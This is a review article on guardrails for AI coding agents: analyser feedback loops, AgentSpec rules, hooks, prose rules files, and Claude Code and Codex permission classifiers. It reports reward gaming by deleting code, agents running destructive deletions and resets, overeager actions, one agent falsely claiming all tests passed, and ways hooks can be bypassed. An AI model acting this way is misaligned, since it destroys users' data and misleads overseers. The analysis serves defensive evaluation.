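Kadam gives two possible explanations, but there isn't enough data to choose between them. The models may have memorized solutions to the old HumanEval problems, so any revision moves them away from a correct answer. Or the scores may have been so close to 100% that they could hardly change except by falling. A third set of tasks, DeepSWE, is also new and tests agents on long jobs in real code repositories. On these tasks, the loop significantly lowered the score of Opus 5.5, from 75.2% to 66.2%, while the other models showed no clear loss.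 It is therefore too early to say that the loop is harmless on new work.

### Why a clean report can hide worse code

An analyser counts code that matches its patterns, and the easiest way to lower the count is often to remove code. Deleting the export feature from the web application would clear the shell alert just as well as rewriting the line. Selecting programs by alert count alone would therefore not favour the rewrite.

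In studies from Kadam's review, a model trained with a reward for code quality alone learned to produce empty programs or comments, and one quality metric gave an effectively empty program a perfect score. In another study from the review, human reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL.

Best-of-n is open to the same problem, even though the model never sees the analyser's output. Take a task that needs a function which always triggers an alert. Suppose that nine in ten programs are correct and use that function, and one in ten leaves it out, is wrong, and still passes the example tests. The ranker picks a wrong program whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

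1 − 0.9^n

That is 10% for one program, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen. Real tasks are rarely this bad, but Kadam found the same tendency. As n grew, best-of-n kept reducing maintainability issues, while HumanEval+ scores fell for both Gemma models.

A system could lower the share of programs that an analyser flags by deleting code. Functional tests rule out the crudest cases, because an empty program fails them. Blyth and colleagues, whose work Kadam reviews, built a loop that sends findings from Bandit and another analyser to GPT-4o and rejects any revision that fails a test. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

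How well the acceptance test guards against errors depends on what it checks. Kadam's loop also had an acceptance test, but it used only the few examples printed in the task, and correctness on HumanEval+ still fell. In the BaxBench case, a test run inside the container would have accepted a server listening on the loopback address, and only a request from outside would have exposed the fault.

Functional tests also don't detect the removal of safety checks that ordinary use never triggers. If a revision drops the line that checks whether a user may delete an export, every test with an authorized user still passes. The analyser probably won't flag the change either, since most of its rules detect dangerous code, not missing protective code. In one study that Kadam cites, adding a static-analysis check to repeated revisions raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%,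 because the rules did not detect the removed defences. Detecting them requires a security test, such as an attempt to delete an export from an account without permission.

Lunghi and colleagues measured how much the results depend on how security is judged. On RiskyPy, they compared unguided generation with four ways of using an analyser, for each of three models. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When the separate judge decided which programs were secure, only 2 of the 12 gains were significant.

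### Errors that match no rule

Analysers miss many faults even within security. In one of the studies that Kadam cites, CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs. Analysers cover still less outside security, because the code that implements a wrong decision is often ordinary. The function that lists customers with no recorded login as unused accounts contains a database query and a comparison, and any general rule that flagged it would also flag thousands of correct programs.

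Few of these studies weight findings by harm. Kadam's ranker gives some findings more weight than others, and the loop handles security first, but neither accounts for how much harm a fault would do. The deletion line triggers the same alert in a script run once on test data as in a service that holds the only copies of customers' data. The number of findings could therefore fall while the most damaging ones remain.

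The attacks in BaxBench come closest to measuring severe errors, since a successful attack means the security hole is exploitable. Best-of-four raised the share of applications that worked and withstood the attacks by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the analyser loop raised it by 3 to 6. The choice of model made a much larger difference. With a single program per task, gpt-oss-120b reached 26.4% and Opus 5.5 reached 58.5%. But stronger models still leave many holes in larger projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real repositories, the closed models and the leading open ones had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

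All of these rules apply to code that a model writes into a program. An agent can also run `rm -r exports/` directly in a shell, and catching that requires a rule that checks shell commands.

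## Rules an agent reads and rules that software enforces

A developer can forbid deletions outside the project folder in two ways. One is to write a rule, such as "never delete anything outside the project", in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session, usually with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The other is to set up a hook, which is software that blocks any command matching a pattern. A model can overlook or misread a written rule, but a hook works the same way however the model interprets it. Hooks reliably stop the commands that match their patterns, but a command that nobody anticipated can do the same damage. Studies have so far tested both kinds of rule on very few severe errors.

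### How an AgentSpec rule works

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing enforced rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to run code. The conditions are short true-or-false functions, and the rule applies only if all of them return true.

The language has four enforcement actions. `stop` ends the task, and `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead. `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and has it plan a different step. `invoke_action` runs an action the developer chose in advance.

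In this notation, a rule about deletions could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_delete_outside_project
trigger shell_command
check
  is_recursive_delete
  !is_inside_project
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the project is in the folder /home/ana/shop, and Ana asks the agent to free some disk space. The model requests the command `rm -r ../exports`. The software evaluates the rule before running the command. `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it, so the first condition is true. The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the target is /home/ana/exports. That folder is outside the project, so the second condition is also true. The software shows Ana the command and waits. If she refuses, the agent's task ends.

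If the model requests `rm -r exports/` instead, the command runs at once because its target is inside the project, even if that folder holds the only copy of the customers' data. The rule can also miss a deletion outside the project. The Python call `shutil.rmtree("../exports")` deletes the same folder as the blocked command, but a function that only looks for `rm` will not block it.

### What AgentSpec caught

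Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a collection of 750 instructions that ask an agent to run risky code, with 30 instructions for each of 25 categories of risk. They wrote 25 rules from the descriptions of these risks. When a rule fired, they examined the program themselves and let it run if it could do no harm.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. Their table shows that the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. In two categories, however, the agent's programs did not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Of the 31 programs the rules missed, 22 were in the side-channel category, where a program leaks a secret indirectly, for instance through how long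 it takes to run. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

These results are weak evidence about severe errors in ordinary use. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the rule against deleting them was never tested. Several of the categories with the most flagged programs involve weak code, such as predictable random numbers, rather than destructive commands. The instructions also state the risky action outright, whereas severe errors in ordinary use occur when a reasonable request leads to a command that nobody expected.

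The experiment with code included no harmless tasks either, so it gives no false alarm rate for everyday programming. The only figures for harmless tasks come from a household robot. With rules in place, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, and its success rate on safe instructions fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The rules take almost no time to run. Evaluating the conditions for a piece of code took 2.83 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a whole run of the agent. Waiting for a person to answer takes much longer.

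Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing 75 of the 750 cases. On the remaining cases, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code, not far below the rate for the hand-written rules, though the two rates do not cover the same programs. Some of the model's rules fitted its examples too closely. For instance, a rule meant to protect configuration files recognized only the files named in the examples. A rule for the robot was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

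Some failures don't involve any operation that such rules look for. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran AgentSpec with three default rules, against file deletion, data uploads and access to system files. The failures it studies include an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its own goal, which can happen without any of those operations.

### Six weeks of failures in one repository

AgentSpec's rules were tested on a prepared set of dangers. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracks rules in daily use, in a private repository of notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Three agent tools edited the repository under one shared set of rules from September 4 to October 15, 2026. The policy was to log any agent mistake that could plausibly happen again and add either a prose rule or an executable check.

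The resulting ledger lists 118 failures. A new or edited prose rule fixed 23 of them, and executable code, such as a hook or a check that runs before each commit, fixed 38. (A commit saves a set of changes to the project's history.) For the other 57, somebody only corrected the affected document or record.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Recurred after the fix | Did not recur | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
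| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Failure of the agent software or provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronization conflict | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

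Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 recurred. This figure may overstate how ineffective the fixes were, because one similar failure counted as a recurrence, while "did not recur" required at least seven days without one. For 53 failures, the study ended before seven days had passed. The table groups failures by kind, not by type of fix, so it doesn't show whether prose rules or executable checks were better at preventing recurrence.

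Documentation becomes stale when a change to one file makes a statement in another file false. Stale documentation was the largest category of failure, but 35 of its 48 entries come from October 14, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a model audit the whole repository twice. Without that day, the category accounts for 13 of 83 failures.

On September 24, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. The documentation then gave wrong counts of scripts and of skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks. New checks on October 3 fixed those counts. Next, the documentation referred to renamed scripts by their old names, which was fixed on October 9. Each check eliminated the kind of error it was written to catch, but a different kind of outdated statement appeared within one to nine days.

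A model that reads everything can find errors that fit no fixed pattern, but it overlooks many. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found on average about half of 47 known stale statements, and nine audits by three different models all missed the same 12. But Sonnet found 80% of 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted as a test. Testing a check only on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it works.

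### What the hooks blocked and what they missed

One of the hooks, guard.py, compares each shell command with a list of destructive patterns. In the records of 74 Claude Code sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 forced recursive deletions and all four attempts at a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. These counts show that agents attempt such commands in ordinary work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi does not say how many of the blocked commands would have done harm, or whether the six deletions that ran were safe, so the hook's false alarm and miss rates can't be calculated.

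The hook made both kinds of mistake. It blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and did so again weeks later. It also missed some forms of `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Its pattern required `reset` to come directly after `git`, but git allows options in between, so `git -C notes reset --hard` did not match. Anyone who knows git could fix this quickly once someone noticed it.

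A scanner for personal data had a similar gap. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, as it was supposed to, but then repeated it in the log entry describing the removal, and the scanner did not check the log.

To stop agents from editing outdated copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that fetched the latest changes every few minutes, but it kept running while agents were working. It set aside and reapplied local edits 197 times, which sometimes caused conflicts in the middle of a session. A lock that pauses the timer while an agent is active solved the problem.

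### Replaying old failures without their fixes

A failure that stops after a fix may have stopped for some other reason. To test whether the fix was responsible, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one identical except for the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then received the original task three times in each copy. The table shows how often the failure occurred.

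| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong counts left in the documentation after adding a skill | Check before commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Prose rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Em-dash in a cover letter | Check before commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destructive git reset | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Prose rule | Task declined | Task declined |

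Wrong counts were the only error that recurred. Without the check, the agent always added the new skill but left at least one old count unchanged. With the check, the software rejected the commit and printed the true count and the lines to change, and the agent corrected them all. The failure comes from the repository, because every new skill makes a written count wrong. A more careful model might search for such counts, but ordinary software can count files without fail. With so few runs, even a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

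The replay of the destructive reset matters most for severe errors, but its result is inconclusive. In the original incident, a git rebase had stopped halfway, and the agent ran `git reset --hard`, which wiped uncommitted notes. In all six replays, Sonnet 5.5 inspected the situation, saved the uncommitted changes to a separate file and finished the job safely. It never attempted the reset, so the hook had nothing to block. With zero resets in six runs, the true reset rate could still be as high as about 39%.

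Both copies in the em-dash replay included the prose rule against em-dashes, so the replay doesn't show whether that rule is still needed. Two older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, wrote an em-dash in 2 of 12 letters despite the rule. The check rejected one of these letters, and the other was committed in a copy without the check.

Sonnet 4.5 was the only older model that did the time-estimate task. Its estimates were too long by at least a factor of two in two of three runs with the prose rule and in two of three without it. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task every time because of a different prose rule, which tells agents to put off inessential work when a deadline is close. The computer's clock was ahead of the old repository, so past deadlines looked imminent. Prose rules can therefore change what an agent does, though the effect here was unwanted.

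Newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes. But the original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Google's agent tool Antigravity, not earlier versions of Sonnet, and a replay may lack the detail that triggered the original failure. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory because they all come from one repository, with three runs per condition.

### Turning instructions into checks

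*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns prose rules into executable checks. It splits an instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. A model rewrites each rule as a complete statement, and another model turns most of the statements into Python checks. Rules that need judgement go to a model that can only issue warnings.

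ContextCov enforces rules about commands with small programs that the shell finds before the real ones. For example, the instruction file of Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`. When an agent types this command, the shell runs ContextCov's own program called npm, which blocks the command, prints the rule and suggests an alternative. An agent could get around the check by calling the real npm by its full path.

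Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. The agent could read the instruction file in every condition. Without checks, 67.0% of its final changes broke no rule, compared with 88.3% when it had checks and up to five rounds of correction. In a third condition, a second model criticized the changes. Sharma reports that only 50.3% broke no rule in this condition, but gives the same count for the second model's own verdicts, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

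The gain from 67.0% to 88.3% is partly built into the method, because the study used the same checks to guide the agent and to grade its work. The checks were also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and agreed with 82.81% of them. The projects' own tests provide more independent evidence. With ContextCov, 57.3% of the changes passed these tests, compared with 53.0% without it, so the strict checks did no visible harm to the work and may have helped slightly. The rules cover style, tools and code structure, so the study doesn't show whether fewer severe errors occurred.

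Many written rules have no matching built-in control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. "Do not run rails credentials" names a command, which a permission setting can block. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent, because the built-in controls apply to commands and file paths, not to the contents of a commit. Yan did not count hooks, because they require extra code, so developers could enforce more rules than this range suggests. However, a CLAUDE.md file does not show developers which of its rules are enforced.

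### Does a prose rule do any good?

The best evidence for prose rules comes from a team at Microsoft that turned review comments on its agents' code into written rules (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026, *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*). Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error for which a rule existed, and none recurred in later sessions. They count 74 exposures, but an exposure is any later session, whether or not the error could have occurred in it. Only four of the 11 sessions mainly involved writing code. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison without the rules.

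In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared agents with and without a rules file. Four agents worked on small web applications, and three of them also faced temptations such as a documented shortcut that would delete data. These agents sent requests to a mock service through a gate, a filter that compares each request with a fixed list. In 90 steps through the gate, agents attempted five forbidden actions, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. Agents asked a person before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it.

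Agents attempted forbidden requests too rarely to show whether the rules file reduced the attempts. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file never ran against the mock service without the gate, so the study can't show how often their forbidden requests would have reached it. In 45 runs with no gate and a file that contained no relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

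The file had a much clearer effect on ordinary work, where it harmed one agent. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file required an identifying key for payments and similar requests, so that sending one twice would not charge a customer twice. Codex CLI also demanded this key for requests where the task hadn't mentioned it, which the rule's wording allowed, and the hidden tests never sent one. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri concludes that a real control should not depend on which agent reads it.

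Rules that software enforces are safer than prose rules for preventing severe errors that fit a pattern. Prose rules failed to protect the production database at PocketOS. But prose rules are still necessary for instructions that no pattern can express, such as keeping the existing architecture.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

Teams add rules after failures and rarely remove them. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. A new check then capped its length, and rules moved into other files. The total rule text peaked at 17,366 words, up from 4,921 at the start. A manual cleanup cut it by about a third, but it then started growing again.

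This seems to be common. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and people were less likely to delete older instructions. About two thirds of removals happened when somebody rewrote most of a file at once.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why a rule exists. Two rules may guard against the same failure, so deleting one is harmless only if the other remains. Finding out for certain which rules are needed would require testing every combination, and 20 rules have over a million combinations. A short note about the failure that prompted each rule avoids most of this work. In an artificial test, a model maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The set ended up about three times as large as necessary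 without notes, and 1.4% larger than necessary with them. In real files, fewer than 1% of instructions include a reason.

Old rules can also contradict new ones. The Microsoft team had a rule that code must close every resource of a certain type after use. It later added a rule against closing a particular kind of network connection, which belonged to that type. A reviewer noticed the conflict, and the team narrowed the older rule.

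Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made a rule necessary and replaying the failure without the rule after each upgrade. The 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Replaying is a sensible way to decide when to retire a rule about punctuation, but it is too weak a test for severe errors. If a model ran the destructive reset in one of every 1,000 such situations, three replays would miss it 99.7% of the time. A hook against a destructive command should stay in place even after many clean replays, because it adds only a few milliseconds per command and an occasional false alarm.

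No list of patterns can show whether Ana wanted the agent to delete the exports folder inside her project. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model for that kind of judgement.

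## A model that approves or blocks each command: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code passes each command to a second model, called the classifier, which compares it with what the user asked for and allows or blocks it. Anthropic released auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people clicking through approval prompts did. But it missed about one in six of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work, mostly because it treated vague requests as permission.

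### Why rules and human approval fell short

The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and compile a program again. A file in the project, the Makefile, defines what "clean" deletes, which may be only the build files in one project but the source code and its whole change history in another. A rule based on the command's text would therefore either interrupt routine work in the first project or allow the loss in the second. Even a complete list of the files to be deleted wouldn't be enough to decide whether to allow the command, because that also depends on whether the user wants them deleted.

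Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes these high acceptance rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they read something closely, though people also reject plans as a matter of taste. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice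 allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". So the realistic alternative to review by a model is, for many users, no review.

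### How a command passes through the gate

Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. Claude Code starts with the user's own rules, which can allow a command, block it or require the user's approval. Claude Code enforces these rules, and the classifier can't overrule a block. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

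Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, apart from some protected files such as the agent's own settings. Anthropic allows this because developers can inspect and undo such edits through version control. This saves a lot of time, but one of the most common kinds of failure never reaches the classifier. An example is the edit an agent made to wrangler.toml, a file inside the project, after the developer had forbidden changes to existing code.

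Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. The first stage answered with a single token, yes or no, and was instructed to block when in doubt. If it allowed the action, the action ran. If it flagged the action, the same model reread the same material and reasoned step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so only the few it flags need the slower reasoning.

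The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Leaving out the last two is partly a defence against attacks, and it also prevents the agent from getting an action approved through its own claims, such as that a branch "definitely" belongs to the user. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's collection of overstepping actions. When Anthropic left out the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

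The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier's input includes a job number that the user never mentioned, but not the search result that the agent took it from.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the context it lacked. The classifier now also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, so it can block a command that breaks a prose rule such as "never force push". Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

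The classifier's rules are written in prose too. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes four levels. Hard blocks, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Soft blocks cover destructive actions such as force-pushes and production deployments. Listed exceptions override soft blocks, and so does an explicit request for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo."

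Suppose Ana asks the agent to free some disk space, and it requests `rm -r exports/` inside her project. One default rule blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but another permits local file operations in the project folder. Ana hasn't named the folder, which counts in favour of blocking. The check for unsaved work may not help, because `git status` normally leaves out folders that a project tells git to ignore, and these often include data exports. A pattern would have let this command through every time. The classifier at least has the information that Ana never mentioned the exports, but its judgement could go either way.

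### What happens after a denial

Claude Code returns each denial to the agent as feedback, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt and doesn't end the session. In most sessions, the feedback now contains only the name of the rule that matched, without an explanation.

As with any retry loop, repeated attempts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent keeps trying to do the same harmful thing in different ways, and the classifier misses each attempt with a probability of 17%. If the misses were independent, the chance that one of three attempts gets through would be

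1 − 0.83³ = 0.43

With ten attempts it would be 84%. Real misses are probably not independent, since a classifier that has detected a danger once is likely to detect a variation of it. The true figure is therefore probably between 17% and these numbers.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These prompts are rare and follow repeated blocked attempts, so people may well read them more carefully than routine ones, though nobody seems to have tested that.

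In March, if a run reached the limit and there was no user to ask, Claude Code ended the run. Now it refuses the action and the agent keeps working. This avoids losing hours of work over a few false alarms, but it removes a safeguard from unattended sessions.

### The March figures

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases of what it calls overeager actions, in which an agent went further than the user had authorized. Employees had refused some of these actions, and somebody flagged the others afterwards.

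The table also shows what these rates would mean for a million reviewed actions, assuming for illustration that 1 in 10,000 is dangerous.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | about 85,000 | about 7 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | about 4,000 | about 17 |

The second stage clears about 81,000 false alarms but lets through ten additional dangerous actions. This is probably a sensible tradeoff, because a tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve would drive users back to turning off all the checks. But the miss rate is partly a choice, since Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions.

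Even with both stages, only 83 of about 4,083 blocked actions, or 2%, would have been dangerous. The number of denials is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the gate prevents. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a denial and calls this evidence that auto mode is having a real effect, but false alarms alone could produce that percentage. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, they would do so if an average session had about 26 reviewed actions.

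The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. If 17% means 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so about 9 to 30 of the 100 dangerous actions might get through. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged over several runs.) Also, somebody noticed all 52 of these actions. If less noticeable actions are also harder for a model to recognize, the true miss rate is higher. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed a much larger share of the actions that overstepped the user's authorization when tasks were made deliberately ambiguous.

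In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger of a force-push or deletion but mistook something in the conversation for permission. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

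In this kind of miss, the classifier recognizes the dangerous command but misjudges whether the user consented to it, so a longer list of destructive commands doesn't address the problem. The mistake matters for severe errors because it can happen just as easily with an irreversible deletion as with a trivial one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current documentation, the user's approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not supposed to clear a block unless the user also names the branch.

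Anthropic did not grade the 52 actions by severity, so we can't tell from the March figures whether the gate catches the worst ones more often than the rest. The figures are also for an older classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default is now Sonnet 5.

Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a substantial improvement for somebody who has switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every command carefully.

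### Human testers against the classifier

Few people seem to read every command carefully. For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment with ordinary approval prompts. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

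The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers also became less alert as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

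| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. Testers and auto mode seem to have trouble with the same commands. Asking a person to confirm everything auto mode allows would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have brought back all the prompts.

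The experiment may make auto mode look better than it is. Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't say how it chose the dangerous commands. These commands were inserted from outside and had nothing to do with what the user asked for, so they were easy cases for a classifier that typically errs by misjudging what the user consented to. The testers had no data of their own to lose and might have been more careful on their own machines. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which a person can avoid by approving everything.

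Still, developers working on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times these testers' rate to match the classifier. The experiment is convincing evidence that routine approval by people catches few dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that the classifier would catch 89% of the dangerous commands that agents actually attempt.

### Severe harm in real sessions

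Anthropic also studied harm in real use, and this time it graded severity. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale, 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

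Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower share at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is the closest any of the evidence comes to showing that a guardrail reduces severe errors and not only common ones. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its monitoring flagged. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain severe harm. Auto mode would do worse whenever the monitoring flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen, since sessions without interruptions tend to run longer and include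 more actions to flag. The monitoring could equally have flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, in which case the true difference would be larger than the published one.

Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was optional in May and June. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anyone who followed this advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse even if both methods were equally good. "Manual" may also be misleading, because almost half of users had rules that approved some commands automatically, so a harmful command may have run without anyone seeing it first.

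The grading is a lesser problem. Models do not grade severity very reliably, as Tang and colleagues found with their coding sessions. But if the grading model made the same mistakes in both groups, this would tend to shrink the difference between them rather than create one. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions, so the margin of error is unknown.

A better comparison may now be possible, because Anthropic changed the default on August 14 and many users moved to auto mode without choosing it. Comparing all of these users' sessions from before and after that date, flagged or not, would remove most of the effect of users choosing their own mode. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that auto mode prevents severe harm at least as well as typical manual approval, and probably better, but the claim that it more than halves such harm isn't well supported.

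### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has had a similar gate, Auto-review, since April 2026. The main difference is that its reviewer, a second agent, checks only requests to go beyond the limits of a sandbox. Codex runs most commands inside this sandbox, which restricts them to the project folder and cuts off the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact version of the session's transcript.

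In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, which Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720, so the reviewer reduced interruptions by a factor of roughly 200.

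Trębacz and colleagues tested for false alarms by running the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, the false alarm rate was 0.9%. But people approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

To measure how often its reviewer misses dangerous actions, OpenAI tested it on invented cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations and weakened security settings. Trębacz and colleagues explain that ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the invented cases, so it missed 9.7%. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, which was measured on real actions.

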